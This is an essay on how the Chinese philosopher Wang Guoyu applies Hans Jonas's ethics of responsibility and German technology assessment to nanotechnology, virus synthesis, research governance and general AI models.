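# Wang Guoyu's use of Hans Jonas's ethics of responsibility for technology

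## Jonas's argument for responsibility to the future

Wang Guoyu is a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai who works on the ethics of new technologies, including nanotechnology, biomedicine and AI. Part of her work is on Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born Jewish philosopher who argued that modern technology gives people alive today duties towards those not yet born. According to her faculty page, Fudan University's *Wang Guoyu*, she took a first degree in philosophy at Fudan in 1984 and worked there as a teaching assistant until 1989. She then studied philosophy and German at the Freie Universität Berlin, finishing a master's degree in 1997. In 2000, while teaching at Dalian University of Foreign Languages, she went to the University of Magdeburg on a German exchange scholarship. By the time she returned to Magdeburg in 2003, she had moved to Dalian University of Technology, where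 she later directed a centre for German philosophy of technology. Dalian University of Technology and the University of Stuttgart jointly supervised her doctorate (2005–2007), and she was a visiting professor in Stuttgart from 2005 to 2008. She has been a professor at Fudan since 2016.

Jonas studied under Martin Heidegger, left Germany after the Nazis took power, fought in the British army and later taught at the New School for Social Research in New York. His *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), the text of a lecture he gave in Los Angeles in 1972, contains a short version of his argument. The full version is the 1979 book *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, in English *The Imperative of Responsibility* and in Chinese 责任原理, "the principle of responsibility". The book found readers well outside philosophy, and Theis (2019) recounts in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung* that the German environmental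 movement made it a work of reference but read it selectively.

### From near effects to distant ones

Jonas begins by arguing that, for most of history, people could injure one another but not nature as a whole. He cites the chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone*, which describes man ploughing the earth year after year without wearying it. Right and wrong therefore applied only to dealings between people, while dealings with things, except in medicine, required only cleverness. The effects of how people treated one another showed quickly and close by. "Love thy neighbor" and Kant's rule against treating a person merely as a means both assume that the agent and the other person are alive at the same time. Good conduct also did not require expert knowledge. Kant thought ordinary intelligence was enough, and nobody blamed a careful, well-meaning person for what an act led to long afterwards.

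Modern technology does not fit this frame. Its effects spread over the globe and outlast the people who set them going, and some of them are irreversible. They also accumulate, and each addition changes the situation in which the next person acts, so earlier experience is a poor guide for later generations. People can now damage the whole biosphere and the human being as well. Jonas discusses drugs and electrodes for controlling behaviour, the slowing of ageing, and the genetic design of future people. The danger does not require malice or accident, and Theis stresses that for Jonas it comes from technology's success.

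Jonas also argues that a responsible agent whose action will have effects for centuries ought to know what those effects will be. No one does, because the power to act has outgrown the ability to predict. He concludes that people have a duty to find out as much as possible and a duty to admit their ignorance. He also counts ignorance of the ultimate consequences as a reason for restraint.

Jonas holds people responsible for the remote effects of the largest technologies even when they cannot foresee those effects in detail. *From "Modern Technology" Criticism to "Future-oriented" Responsibility Ethics* (Wu, 2018) lists his three conditions for responsibility: the act affects the world, the agent controls it, and the agent can to some degree foresee the result. The third condition seems to excuse people from answering for what nobody can foresee, but Jonas writes in his essay that people can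 know the "extremism as such" of these effects, and he considers that enough foresight. An engineer in 1973, for example, could not have said what genetic redesign would do to the species, but could have said that it would affect the species.

In the last step of his argument, Jonas derives duty from power. He says in the 1979 book that when someone else's welfare has come into my keeping, my control over it includes an obligation for it; Gabriel (2018) reprints the passage in *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1*, a handout for ethics students. Wu explains that the passage relies on a distinction between formal and substantive responsibility. Formal responsibility means answering for what one has done, as in a court. Substantive responsibility concerns what still has to be done for the sake of whatever lies within one's power, and it grows with that power. People who will live in three hundred years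 lie within the power of people now, and they cannot vote, sue or bargain. As Jonas puts it, "The non-existent has no lobby". He concludes that the duty must run in one direction only, whereas a view of ethics as a contract between parties might recognise no duty without a claimant.

### The imperative and the newborn child

Jonas formulates the duty as a principle of responsibility, modelled on Kant's categorical imperative. In the positive wording, people must act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life"; the 1979 book adds "on earth". In the negative wording, the effects must not be "destructive of the future possibility of such life".

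The resemblance to Kant is mostly superficial. Kant asks whether I could will, without contradicting myself, that everyone act as I do. Jonas points out that we can conceive without contradiction of humanity coming to an end, or of securing present happiness through the misery of later generations, so Kant's test cannot rule out either. Jonas considers the actual effects of actions over time, and he addresses governments and other collective agents more than individuals, since a single private choice seldom has consequences on this scale.

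The word "genuine" matters because Jonas wants to protect what he calls the essence of human beings as well as their existence, so a population kept alive but drugged into contentment would not satisfy him. He says less about what this essence consists of. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, takes its core to be people's capacity to govern themselves, which the living must leave open to their successors.

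Jonas accepts that what does not exist has no claim to exist, and he says in the book that an obligation towards it is hard to justify in theory and perhaps impossible to justify without religion. His first duty is therefore to ensure that there are human beings at all. It is a responsibility "to the idea of Man", in the words Chernilo quotes, rather than to any particular future person. He then points to a one-sided obligation that everyone already recognises, that of a parent to a newborn child.

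A newborn has agreed to nothing and can offer nothing in return, but Jonas thinks its mere presence obliges its parents, because they brought it into being and it will die without care. Their responsibility covers the whole of the child's life, continues without a break, and looks towards a future in which the child can take on responsibilities of its own. Jonas finds the same three features in the statesman's responsibility for a community, though a politician chooses the office and a parent cannot resign. The model leaves a gap, because the newborn exists and the people of the year 2300 do not. Jonas tries to close it by connecting each birth to the survival of humanity. With every birth, he writes, humanity begins again in the face of mortality, so responsibility for its continuation is already involved. This is suggestive, but a duty to feed an existing child does not obviously include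 a duty to ensure that more children are born.

### Fear as a method, and a worked example

A principle that protects "genuine human life" gives little help until someone can say what would destroy that life. Jonas therefore proposes a heuristics of fear, a method of imagining what could be lost to discover what must be protected. People often cannot define a good until they see it in danger; in Jonas's phrase, "we know what is at stake" only once we know that it is at stake. The method consists of well-informed thought experiments. The 1973 essay contains one, though Jonas had not yet named the method. If biology abolished death, people would have to abolish birth too, to avoid overcrowding. The result would be an old world without children, in which nobody saw anything for the first time. Picturing this loss shows a value in mortality that few people would have listed beforehand.

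In the essay, Jonas still doubted that fear could do much for the distant future, because people fear what may affect them personally. By 1979 he was asking people to cultivate fear for the future. In his *Laudatio* when Jonas received the German book trade's Peace Prize, Robert Spaemann (1987) distinguished this fear from panic and from anxiety about one's own fate. He described it as an appropriate emotional response, shaped by reason, to a real danger to life on earth.

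Jonas moves from the method to a rule for decisions, the priority of the bad prognosis. Long-range forecasts are always uncertain, and anyone who wants to go ahead can use that uncertainty to dismiss a warning. Jonas therefore builds the uncertainty into his ethics. When the existence or essence of humanity is at stake, a credible forecast of disaster outweighs a forecast of benefit.

An example with invented numbers shows how far this departs from ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. A project has a 99% chance of a gain of 100 units and a 1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe. Its expected value is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. If the planners count the catastrophe as a loss of 5,000 units, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 5,000 = 49, and they should proceed. The break-even loss is 9,900 units. If they count the catastrophe as a loss of one million, the expected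 value falls to −9,901 and they should stop, but a gain of two million would raise it to 1,970,000 and they should proceed again. By this reasoning, a large enough gain can justify risking any finite loss.

Jonas's answer would depend on the catastrophe. If the project might permanently poison one valley, the harm would be terrible and irreversible, but it would not endanger humanity as a whole. His special rule would not apply, and the planners could weigh the valley against the gain, subject to whatever other duties they owe the people living there. If the project might cause human extinction, or permanently leave people incapable of responsibility, he would refuse it at both 100 units and two million. No one may take that risk, because humanity's future is not theirs to risk. Future people cannot consent to it, and Jonas holds that humanity, unlike an individual, has no right to suicide.

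A defender of expected value could try to reach the same verdict by assigning extinction a value of minus infinity. But this would forbid any action with even a tiny chance of ending humanity, and perhaps inaction as well. Jonas avoids this problem only by requiring the bad forecast to be credible. He does not say how probable an outcome must be to count as credible, whether 1% or one in a million, and much of the rule's practical force depends on that threshold.

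### Three objections

Philosophers have mostly criticized the foundation of Jonas's argument. Jonas wants his duty to rest on more than shared feeling, so he looks for value in nature itself. He argues that living things pursue purposes, above all staying alive, and that having purposes is better than having none. He concludes that being has a claim on those who can protect it. David Hume had warned against inferring an "ought" from an "is" in this way, and G. E. Moore later criticized a version of this inference as the naturalistic fallacy. For example, the fact that a cat tries to survive does not imply that anyone ought to help it.

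Jonas replies by returning to the newborn, whose "mere breathing uncontradictably addresses an ought to the world around". He thinks this one case is enough to refute the dogma that facts never carry obligations. Spaemann agrees, arguing that although the infant is no partner in rational debate, either the sight of it obliges us or there is no moral obligation at all. The example does show that people recognise some duties without deriving them from a theory, but it hardly shows that the duty follows from the breathing, since observers who feel obliged may be applying a norm they already hold. Jonas partly concedes this. In a note to the 1979 book, he allows that his central axiom, the superiority of purpose over purposelessness, is something of an *argumentum ad hominem* because it exploits a preference his readers already have. Theis concludes that the metaphysics remains a postulate and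 a weak basis for the ethics, but he points out that one can read the book in an ontologically "weak" version, keeping the diagnosis of technology and leaving the theory of being aside. Jonas himself attributed the book's enormous effect to a general sense that something could go wrong with humanity, not to its philosophical groundwork.

A more practical worry is that fear will block technologies that would themselves have prevented harm. Theis complains that Jonas gives too little weight to the opportunities in technical progress, and that experts often contradict one another about consequences, which leaves politicians unsure which bad prognosis to heed. Spaemann's defence makes the worry sharper in one respect. He wants to reverse the burden of proof, so that those who plan an action must show it to be harmless, and few innovators could ever meet that standard in full. But he confines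 the demand to large-scale, irreversible damage to life on earth, a limit close to Jonas's own. (A milder and better-known relative is the precautionary principle, the policy rule that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off protection against serious harm.)

In a passage that Gabriel reprints from page 79 of the German edition, Jonas also answers that staking everything that belongs to others can be justified only to avert the greatest evil, never to bring about the greatest good. Most great technological ventures fail this test because they aim at improvement, but some would pass. In a variant of the invented example, doing nothing carries a 3% chance of extinction and the project lowers it to 1%. The exception seems to allow this project because it is now a rescue, so the charge that Jonas must oppose every dangerous technology is wrong. He is less help when the 3% is in dispute,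 with one group of experts predicting disaster if the project goes ahead and another predicting disaster if it does not. Both sides have a bad prognosis, and a rule that favours bad prognoses gives no way to choose between them.

The most uncomfortable objection is political. In 1973 Jonas already doubted that representative government could protect future generations, since officials answer to present interests. He went further in the book, where he called democracy "at least temporarily unfit" for a policy of severe renunciation and spoke of a reluctant choice between forms of tyranny. He even considered whether leaders might need something like Plato's "noble lie", a deception for the public good. Chernilo reads this as a preference for benevolent technocracy, encouraged by a mistaken admiration for central planning in the socialist states. He also argues from Jonas's own theory that if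 self-government is what makes a future human life worth protecting, it is odd to be so ready to suspend it now.

Other passages in the same book count against this. Jonas criticises Marxism for treating all of nature as raw material, and he says a free system, as long as it can guard against its own excesses, is morally preferable to an unfree one, even where the unfree one serves some important interests better. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, offers a more ingenious defence, arguing that the passages on tyranny are an exercise in the heuristics of fear. On this reading, Jonas describes a future without freedom so that readers will restrain themselves while they still have the choice. This fits his general view of warnings. The Claremont Review of Books, in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, quotes his remark that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its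 coming".

Dinneen's reading is attractive, but it probably explains away too much. In a 1992 interview with *Der Spiegel*, which Theis cites, Jonas still suspected that democracy as it then worked was unsuited to the long run, and he took it for granted that individuals would have to give up freedoms. He seems to have been stating his own opinion. The demand to protect humanity's essence adds to the difficulty, because somebody has to say what that essence is. Theis asks who would have the authority to do so, and Jonas named no person or body. When asked in the same interview how humanity could avert the danger to its future on earth, he said he had no answer.

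## How Wang turns responsibility into guidance for uncertain technologies

Jonas tells people what they must not destroy, but a ministry deciding whether to license a new material also needs estimates of the dangers and a way to decide when competent people disagree about them. The priority of the bad prognosis settles only cases in which humanity as a whole is at stake and only one option carries credible forecasts of disaster. Most decisions about technology have lower stakes and are less clear-cut. Later German philosophers worked on how to make such decisions, and Wang did part of her training among them. According to the encyclopedia article *German Perspectives*, by the early 2000s philosophers of technology in Germany were giving up their old division into schools and working on particular problems, more pragmatically and with other disciplines.

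### Hubig's provisional morality

Christoph Hubig, a professor in Stuttgart during Wang's years there, presents the ethics of technology in *Die Kunst des Möglichen II* (2007) as a provisional morality, a set of rules that guide action while final ethical foundations remain disputed. The phrase goes back to René Descartes, who resolved in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) to doubt everything he had learned and needed working rules to live by in the meantime. He would follow moderate opinions, because he would go less far wrong if they were mistaken, and avoid promises that would prevent him from acting on better judgment later. Hubig applies the idea to societies whose members disagree about values but still have to make decisions about power stations and gene therapies.

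He is dissatisfied with an ethics made up of prohibitions because it neglects the risks of omission, meaning the harm that results from passing up a technology. He is also dissatisfied with an ethics that defines the good and steers towards it. He argues that any ideal definite enough to give direction is one-sided, and that experts will soon point out what the ethicist has overlooked.

Hubig starts instead from the observation that technology both supplies means to ends and affects what people can do more broadly. A house keeps out the weather, but it also opens up a range of ways of living. Large technical systems open up possibilities for whole populations, and can also close them. In his view, the special task of technology ethics is to shape these possibilities so that people can still manage opportunities and risks when they appear and still argue about what to do. The basic test in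 *Die Kunst des Möglichen II* is therefore whether a technology preserves people's ability to act.

Hubig adds a theory of what he calls *Dissensmanagement*, the management of disagreement. He had published on the subject since 1994 (*Veröffentlichungen*, Hubig, 2024). People who cannot agree about a technology may still agree on how to handle their disagreement. He distinguishes strategies for handling a dispute from higher-level strategies for choosing among them.

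For example, engineers can seal radioactive waste so that nobody will reach it again, or store it so that later generations can retrieve it. Experts may disagree about whether the sealed site will leak, and Jonas's special rule does not cover a danger of this size. A provisional morality seems to favour retrievable storage, because successors could then correct a mistake. But they would also have to guard the site, and a society in collapse might not manage that. Keeping the waste retrievable therefore imposes a burden that narrows their other options, and Hubig's test does not by itself determine how to weigh the option they keep against those they lose.

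Wang's approach helps somewhat with a case Jonas could not resolve, in which experts on each side predict a bad outcome. Both groups might accept a small trial that someone can stop. If no reversible trial is possible, the deadlock remains.

### Technology assessment and the precautionary principle

A rule about keeping options open helps little if people do not know which options a technology will close. They can investigate this through technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely consequences and the values at stake, which is meant to inform decisions about it. Technology assessment began in the US Congress. The German parliament set up its own office in 1990, and Armin Grunwald, a physicist turned philosopher, has led it since 2002. In the interview *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology*, Grunwald and Frigo (2026) discuss three settings for this work: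 advising policymakers, informing public debate and taking part in engineering. Assessors have no data from the future, so they borrow models from economics, engineering and other fields to connect present knowledge with later effects.

Grunwald argued in 1999 that ethics and assessment each fail on their own. Ethicists tend to know too little about the facts and about how policy works, which he calls an operational deficit. Assessors have a normative deficit when they present their advice as neutral and don't justify the values behind it. For example, an assessor might report that a solvent will cause two extra illnesses a year in a factory and save the company a million euros, but those figures don't determine whether the trade-off is acceptable.

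Hubig and Grunwald disagree about how much ethics should attempt. In a 1996 paper, Grunwald wanted to confine it to rational methods for settling conflicts over risk. Hubig objects that this turns the ethics of technology into a "technique of ethics" and leaves everything outside the risk disputes without ethical guidance. The German philosophers Hans Lenk and Matthias Maring keep closer to Jonas's vocabulary. In *Technikbewertung*, they treat technology assessment as the test case of a precautionary ethics of responsibility and ask which people and institutions must answer for the results.

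Assessment often ends in uncertainty, and governments that want to act before the science is settled then turn to the precautionary principle. In *The Ethical Principle of Risk Governance*, Yuexin Wang (2026), a different author from Wang Guoyu, traces the concept to a German clean-air bill drafted in 1970 and passed in 1974. German policy held that the government should prevent actions that cause harm, and that for actions that cause risk it should analyse the danger and order precautions where appropriate. Officials also connected precaution with responsibility to future generations, giving forest decline as an example of irreversible damage. The Rio Declaration of 1992 made the principle global and applied it to threats of serious or irreversible harm. A UNESCO commission later broadened its scope to "morally unacceptable harm", which includes harm that is unfair to present or future generations.

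The 1970 draft predates both Jonas's 1972 lecture and his 1979 book, so Wang Guoyu's appeal to precaution is not by itself evidence that she is following Jonas. Precaution also covers far more kinds of harm than his rule does, and it usually leaves regulators free to choose a proportionate measure. San Francisco's version, for instance, contains the phrase "cost-effective measures", a qualification that Jonas would not allow where human survival is in question.

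### Wang's work on the German debate

Wang has done much to bring this German literature to Chinese readers. In 2005 she and Hubig published an article in Chinese on the methods of technology assessment and value conflict. According to Fudan University, she ran a state-funded project on the theoretical foundations and social mechanisms of German technology ethics from 2009 to 2012. The university also lists a book on the same subject, *The Theory and Mechanism of Technical Ethics in Germany* (2018). Hubig's 2007 book has also appeared in Chinese.

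The plan of the 2018 book gives some idea of her interests. The chapter on the main schools has sections on the responsibility ethics of Hans Sachsse and Lenk, Dieter Birnbacher's utilitarianism, and Grunwald's procedural ethics. Neither Jonas nor Hubig has a named section, although one heading is "future-oriented ecological ethics". Another chapter covers the mechanisms through which ethics has an effect: the parliamentary assessment office, the national ethics council, the engineers' association, citizens' forums, the media, non-governmental organisations and companies. The final chapter draws lessons for China. Judging by this plan, institutions are as much a part of German technology ethics as theory is, though Jonas had least to say about them.

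### The 2011 review of nanoethics

Nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, gave Wang a case in which nearly everything was uncertain. Wang, Gong and Zhang (2011) review the debate for Chinese scientists in *纳米伦理* ("Nanoethics") and trace nanoethics to two worries. One was fear of the technology itself. In 1986 the futurist Eric Drexler imagined that self-replicating machines might threaten life on earth, and in 2003 the environmental group ETC called for a worldwide pause in research. The other worry was that such fears would stop the technology. In 2001 the American nanotechnology programme had set aside 16 to 28 million dollars for research on social effects, but less than half was spent. Three researchers who reported this warned that closing the gap between science and ethics was the only way to avoid a moratorium.

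Most of the dangers that Wang and colleagues describe next are more immediate than Drexler's. Nanoparticles can enter the body and the environment during manufacture, transport or disposal, so the workers who handle them are among the first at risk. Tiny transmitters in clothing or food could track people, and a chip holding someone's genetic and medical record could help an employer or insurer discriminate. Artificial red blood cells might keep a heart-attack patient alive for hours but might also give a healthy athlete extra oxygen, and it is hard to say where treatment ends and enhancement begins. Very small weapons would be easy to trade in secret. The profits may go to a few companies and rich countries while displaced workers and poorer countries bear the burdens.

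The review discusses future people mainly through Grunwald, who separates justice among the living from intergenerational justice (代际正义), meaning fairness between people living now and those who will live later. He suggests that nanotechnology might improve intergenerational justice by saving materials and energy while making present inequalities worse. This complicates the picture familiar from Jonas, in which living people enjoy a technology's benefits and later generations bear the harm. The review also includes an argument very similar to Jonas's, that altering human beings is impermissible because humanity is worth preserving as a species, but it comes from the philosopher Nicole Hassoun.

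Wang and colleagues think that nanotechnology is more deeply uncertain than a machine whose performance varies with outside conditions. Researchers do not agree on what it is, since the name refers to a size and almost every discipline now works at that size. Its purposes are also open, because it is an "enabling" technology, one that makes other things possible, and nobody can say where its combination with biotechnology or computing will lead. When people judged its effects on society, they were judging visions more than products. Even carefully built scenarios, whether optimistic or pessimistic, rely on present knowledge and norms, which Wang and colleagues consider a weakness.

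Wang and colleagues describe a moral dilemma. By the time a technology is mature, its damage may be irreversible, but regulating it while it exists only as a vision also carries moral risks. They argue that uncertainty makes ethical reflection more necessary, and that doing nothing would evade responsibility. Jonas took ignorance as a reason for restraint, but they treat it as a reason for earlier and better assessment.

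They set out three methods:

- **Prospective assessment** starts from the known properties of a material and predicts what it might do. Regulators can use it to design protection against toxic particles.
- **Process-tracking assessment** compares a nanotechnology with what it would replace. Researchers in Karlsruhe, for example, compared a nano-coating with water-based, solvent-based and powder coatings to estimate its ecological effects.
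- **Constructive assessment** follows a technology from basic research to disposal, with different responsible parties and different precautions at each stage. The scope for preventing harm is greatest during research and shrinks as the technology takes shape.

The constructive method fits Hubig's concern with preserving options, although the review does not cite him. Changing a particle's coating is cheap in the laboratory but expensive once an industry has built factories around the particle. A weakness of the method is that people have the most power to change a technology at the research stage, when they know the least about where it will lead.

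Wang and colleagues also describe "real-time" assessment, an American model that involves social scientists in research from the beginning. Its practitioners study earlier controversies, such as the one over genetically modified food, map who is doing what research, consult the public and help choose among research strategies. According to the review, they pay less attention to a technology's dangers than to whether the public will accept its consequences. This priority is questionable because people may accept a bad risk even when well informed, and may reject a good technology when badly informed.

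### Public participation and global rules

The case for public participation in the review rests on rights and justice as well as on winning acceptance. Taxpayers fund most of the basic research, so they have a right to know where it is going and to take part in policy. The gains from advanced technology often go to a minority while the majority carry the ecological and health risks, and Wang and colleagues think justice requires giving those at risk a say. They add that nanotechnology will not develop steadily without public support, and they cite the controversy over genetically modified rice in China as a sign that people there were demanding more information and choice.

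This kind of participation requires informed participants, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the review that most people knew little about nanotechnology. Scientists therefore have a duty to explain its benefits and dangers openly. Philosophers and social scientists can mediate, and Wang and colleagues even call them trained representatives of the public interest. This description is generous to their own profession, because the public did not choose these representatives.

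In the review, Wang and colleagues ask the public to share responsibility for the future as well as for present society. People not yet born cannot attend a forum, which is the difficulty Jonas began with. Living citizens may speak for them, but a citizens' panel of today's workers, patients and taxpayers could follow a fair process and still agree on a policy that benefits its members and harms future generations. Wang and colleagues propose no separate safeguard against this.

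They also argue that no country can deal with nanotechnology alone. They use "governance" to mean continuing coordination among governments, companies and other groups, with less reliance on command. When they wrote, no country had a legal framework specifically for nanotechnology, and each had an economic and military interest in moving fast. They supported a UNESCO plan to have experts identify the ethical issues, examine possible international action and work towards a shared framework with a permanent international committee. Without such an agreement, they warn, hostile competition would end up obstructing the technology itself.

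### The review beside Jonas's rule

The review does not mention Jonas in its text or cite him among its 43 references. On method, Wang and colleagues rely on Grunwald, whose 2008 book on nanotechnology they cite five times. They do invoke a "principle of responsibility" and a principle of "prospective responsibility", but their term is 责任原则, whereas the Chinese title of Jonas's book uses 责任原理. They attach concrete duties to this principle. Scientists must promptly tell the public, and above all exposed workers, what they learn about toxicity. Precaution requires practical safety measures during development, and workers have a right to know about risks and to choose whether to take them.

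The review is much more useful than Jonas's ethics for a factory that makes nanoparticle coatings. It gives managers steps to follow, namely testing, disclosure, protection and comparison, whereas Jonas's special rule does not apply. Jonas has the clearer answer when a self-replicating machine might consume the living world. If the forecast is credible, no gain can justify building the machine. Wang and colleagues mention this danger and remark that Drexler's prediction seems somewhat alarmist, but they do not say what should follow if it proved well founded.

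They come closest to setting a limit in their conclusion, where they ask whether every possibility ought to become real and who decides. Jonas asks these questions too, but their recommendations concern how to develop nanotechnology responsibly, and they insist that ethical reflection does not mean opposing it. The review explains whom to consult and what to measure, but gives no rule for when to stop. This is a loss compared with Jonas, though perhaps a small one for most of the products the review discusses.

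### Synthesising a virus

*Prudently conduct the engineering and synthesis of the SARS-CoV-2 virus* (2020), by Ma, Wang and others, concerns a danger closer to the kind Jonas had in mind. Fudan University lists Wang as the corresponding author. Once researchers have published a virus's genome, a well-equipped laboratory can build the virus without waiting for samples from patients, which can speed up work on drugs and vaccines. The same technique could also give careless or hostile people access to a dangerous pathogen.

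The title calls for prudence in doing the work, which assumes that some of it should go ahead. Jonas would not necessarily object, because even a terrible pandemic need not threaten humanity's existence, and he allowed extreme risks to avert the greatest evil. But that exception is hard to apply to virus synthesis. Supporters can say the research will save lives, opponents can say it is likely to cause the next outbreak, and both may be right about different experiments. Prudence therefore requires rules for each experiment, such as who may order the DNA, which changes to the virus are off limits and who can halt the work.

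### Governance that needs justifying

Such rules need people to enforce them, and the enforcers can also do wrong. In *科技伦理治理的三重境界* ("Three Levels of Ethical Governance of Science and Technology"), Wang (2023) addresses this problem by distinguishing three meanings of ethical governance. The first is dealing with violations at the frontier of research, which makes ethical problems the object of governance. The second is using ethics as a tool, a set of binding norms for governing science. The third and highest concerns whether the governance itself is good. Its process and purpose must be responsible, serve human well-being and be morally justifiable.

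At the nanoparticle factory, inspectors who punish the owners for hiding toxicity results are dealing with a violation, while a regulator who requires an ethics review before production is using ethics as a tool. If the review board meets in secret, hears only from the company and approves everything, the factory has complied with every rule, but Wang would still have grounds to call the governance bad.

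Wang's demand that both the purpose and the process be justified is relevant to the political objection to Jonas, who considered whether leaders might have to deceive the public to save humanity. Such leaders could claim a good purpose but would have trouble justifying the process. Wang does not present the three levels as a reply to Jonas, and a defender of his passages on deception could answer that survival justifies the process as well.

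Her standard also doesn't specify who is owed the justification. In 2011 she and her colleagues gave the public a large part in that judgement. Wang introduces the 2023 argument by calling ethical governance an important way to promote the "healthy and sustainable development" of science and technology. Usually that aim and human well-being will support the same decision. They conflict when an honest review finds that a line of research ought to end, and a body whose job is to promote science may then find that hard to say.

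## Responsibility and long-term consequences in Wang's writing on AI

Wang's three levels of governance are easiest to apply to a site that someone can inspect, such as a laboratory or factory. Digital technology often has no such site, a difficulty Wang had already addressed in a 2021 article with the computer scientist Mei Hong. They describe a digital world developing alongside the physical one. They attribute its ethical problems to the people and things in it being both virtual and "out of domain", which means roughly that they circulate detached from their original setting. For example, the results of a blood test taken for a patient's treatment can end up in an insurer's pricing formula.

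Wang and Mei review three existing responses. The first is criticism of "dataism", the belief that everything is a flow of data and is worth what it adds to data processing, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari described in *Homo Deus*. The second is to build ethics into algorithms and objects, such as a car engine that will not start until the driver fastens the seat belt. The third is responsible innovation, which builds anticipation, reflection and public participation into research and development. Wang and Mei connect this approach with law and policy. He Wei (2024), in *生成式人工智能技术的伦理风险及负责任创新治理研究* ("Ethical Risks of Generative AI and Responsible Innovation Governance"), later applied responsible innovation to generative AI and divided it into anticipation, reflection, deliberation and feedback.

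Wang and Mei also want the public to be able to take part in the digital transformation and in governing it, and they recommend putting as much effort into people's digital abilities as into digital infrastructure. Jonas, whom they do not cite, placed less hope in the public, and digitally skilled voters could still put their own interests before those of their grandchildren.

### General models and shared errors

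In 2022 Wang and colleagues published *Ethics and Governance of General Models*, a paper on models (通用模型) that developers train on huge amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. Teng Yan was the first author and Wang Yingchun the third. Both worked at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which helped fund the study and was building such models itself. The paper's technical examples are now dated. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and more than 320 applications were using it by February 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared.

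Wang and colleagues derive most of the ethical problems from two properties. The first is emergence. A model's abilities appear during training instead of being programmed one by one, and some surprise the developers. Wang and colleagues cite the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who argued that adding parameters can change a model's behaviour qualitatively, and quickly enough to bring new risks as well as new abilities.

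The other property is homogeneity. Developers use similar designs for text, images, video and protein structures, and many products are built on the same few models. A flaw in a general model therefore passes to everything that depends on it. Wang and colleagues describe this with the Chinese idiom 一荣俱荣，一损俱损 ("all prosper together and all suffer together").

This matters even if no single product becomes less reliable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a diagnostic program has a flaw that makes it miss a certain disease. If a patient goes to two clinics whose programs were built independently, the chance that both programs have the flaw is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If both programs are built on one general model and would inherit the flaw from it, the chance is 1 in 100, which makes the second opinion much less useful.

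### Algorithms, data and computing power

Wang and colleagues sort the risks by where they arise, and at the level of algorithms they worry that models fail in ways people do not expect. In 2015 Google researchers altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for a human eye to notice, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. A later OpenAI model identified a green apple as an iPod, with 99.7% confidence, after someone stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it. People recognise a panda by its black ears and eye patches, whereas the classifier relied on statistical associations that its developers could not fully inspect. Such an error does little harm in a game of chess, but it could do more if the same general model supports a medical diagnosis or a court's decision.

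The training data bring other risks, because developers train general models mostly on unlabelled text and images that contain insults, stereotypes and private information. When OpenAI tested its CLIP model on 10,000 photographs of faces, the model was more likely to label men and people under 20 as criminals, and women as nannies. Wang and colleagues warn that AI can deepen such biases and even make them a standard. If a developer has used personal data unlawfully, every product built on the model has the same privacy risk.

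Computing power is the topic closest to Jonas's concern with the future. Wang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and others, who estimated that training various language models emitted between 0.012 and 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. They also cite David Patterson's finding that most companies used more energy running such models than training them. These estimates are a poor guide to current systems, but the ethical point does not depend on them. Wealthy countries get most of the benefits while poorer ones suffer most from global warming, which is a question of justice among people alive today. The emissions also affect later generations, which Wang and colleagues call a matter of intergenerational justice. They give this one sentence and do not say how much energy use would be unfair to those generations or who should represent them.

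### Models between people and the world

The philosophical part of the paper relies on Don Ihde, an American philosopher who studied how instruments come between people and the world. Glasses become almost part of the wearer's body, while a dashboard gives the driver readings to interpret. Wang and colleagues think a general model can work in both ways, and call the resulting relation "human–model (data)–world". The model works as a mirror that reflects its training data directly and the world only indirectly. If most training texts that mention a group are hostile to it, the model's answers may be hostile too.

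They add that the choice of data, the criteria for choosing and the definitions of key concepts all affect the result. For this they cite the 2005 article on technology assessment that Wang wrote with Hubig. The citation shows that her German training contributed to her work on AI through technology assessment.

This analysis also explains why Wang and colleagues were dissatisfied with the remedies of the time. Developers were filtering offensive text with Perspective API, a tool that relied on human ratings. If six out of ten raters called a comment toxic, its score was 0.6. Wang and colleagues object that the score measures how likely people are to find a text harmful, not how harmful it is, and that raters from another culture might disagree. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages and reviewed every proposed use of early versions of GPT-3, stopping those that might cause harm. Wang and colleagues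 accept that such measures reduce risk, but they argue that when one company monopolizes ethical review, the review becomes less effective and the risk to users increases.

They propose oversight with three features:

- **Open:** committees from several disciplines assess models under transparent rules, with outside review and a reasonable division of ethical authority. They consider the particular places and groups a model will affect.
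- **Full-process:** ethical work continues from the training data through to the finished product, and both researchers and users receive training in ethics.
- **Value-embedded:** developers use responsible innovation and value-sensitive design, which means designing a technology from the start so that it respects stated human values.

The third feature is the hardest to put into practice because the stated values can conflict. A hospital that wants to check whether its model treats ethnic groups equally may have to record patients' ethnicity, which some patients will reasonably find intrusive. Wang and colleagues say developers should anticipate such conflicts, but they don't say which values should take priority.

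### The general-models paper beside Jonas

The 2022 paper does not name Jonas, so its similarities to his work are not evidence that he influenced it. The closest similarity is a concern with uncertain effects. Jonas worried mainly about effects in the distant future. With emergent abilities, the uncertainty begins earlier, because developers may not know what a model can do when they finish it. Wang and colleagues call for better evaluation, more intelligible models and a larger role for people in decisions, whereas Jonas would counsel restraint.

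Wang's writing on AI also shares Jonas's concern with effects that spread and accumulate. For Jonas, effects accumulate mainly from one generation to the next, whereas homogeneity, the reliance of many products on the same model, can spread an error through thousands of products at once. A correction can spread the same way if the developer repairs the shared model and the products adopt the new version, which makes many AI errors more reversible than the damage Jonas feared. The exceptions are harms that have already happened, such as a wrongful conviction, and biases that have entered records developers will use to train later models.

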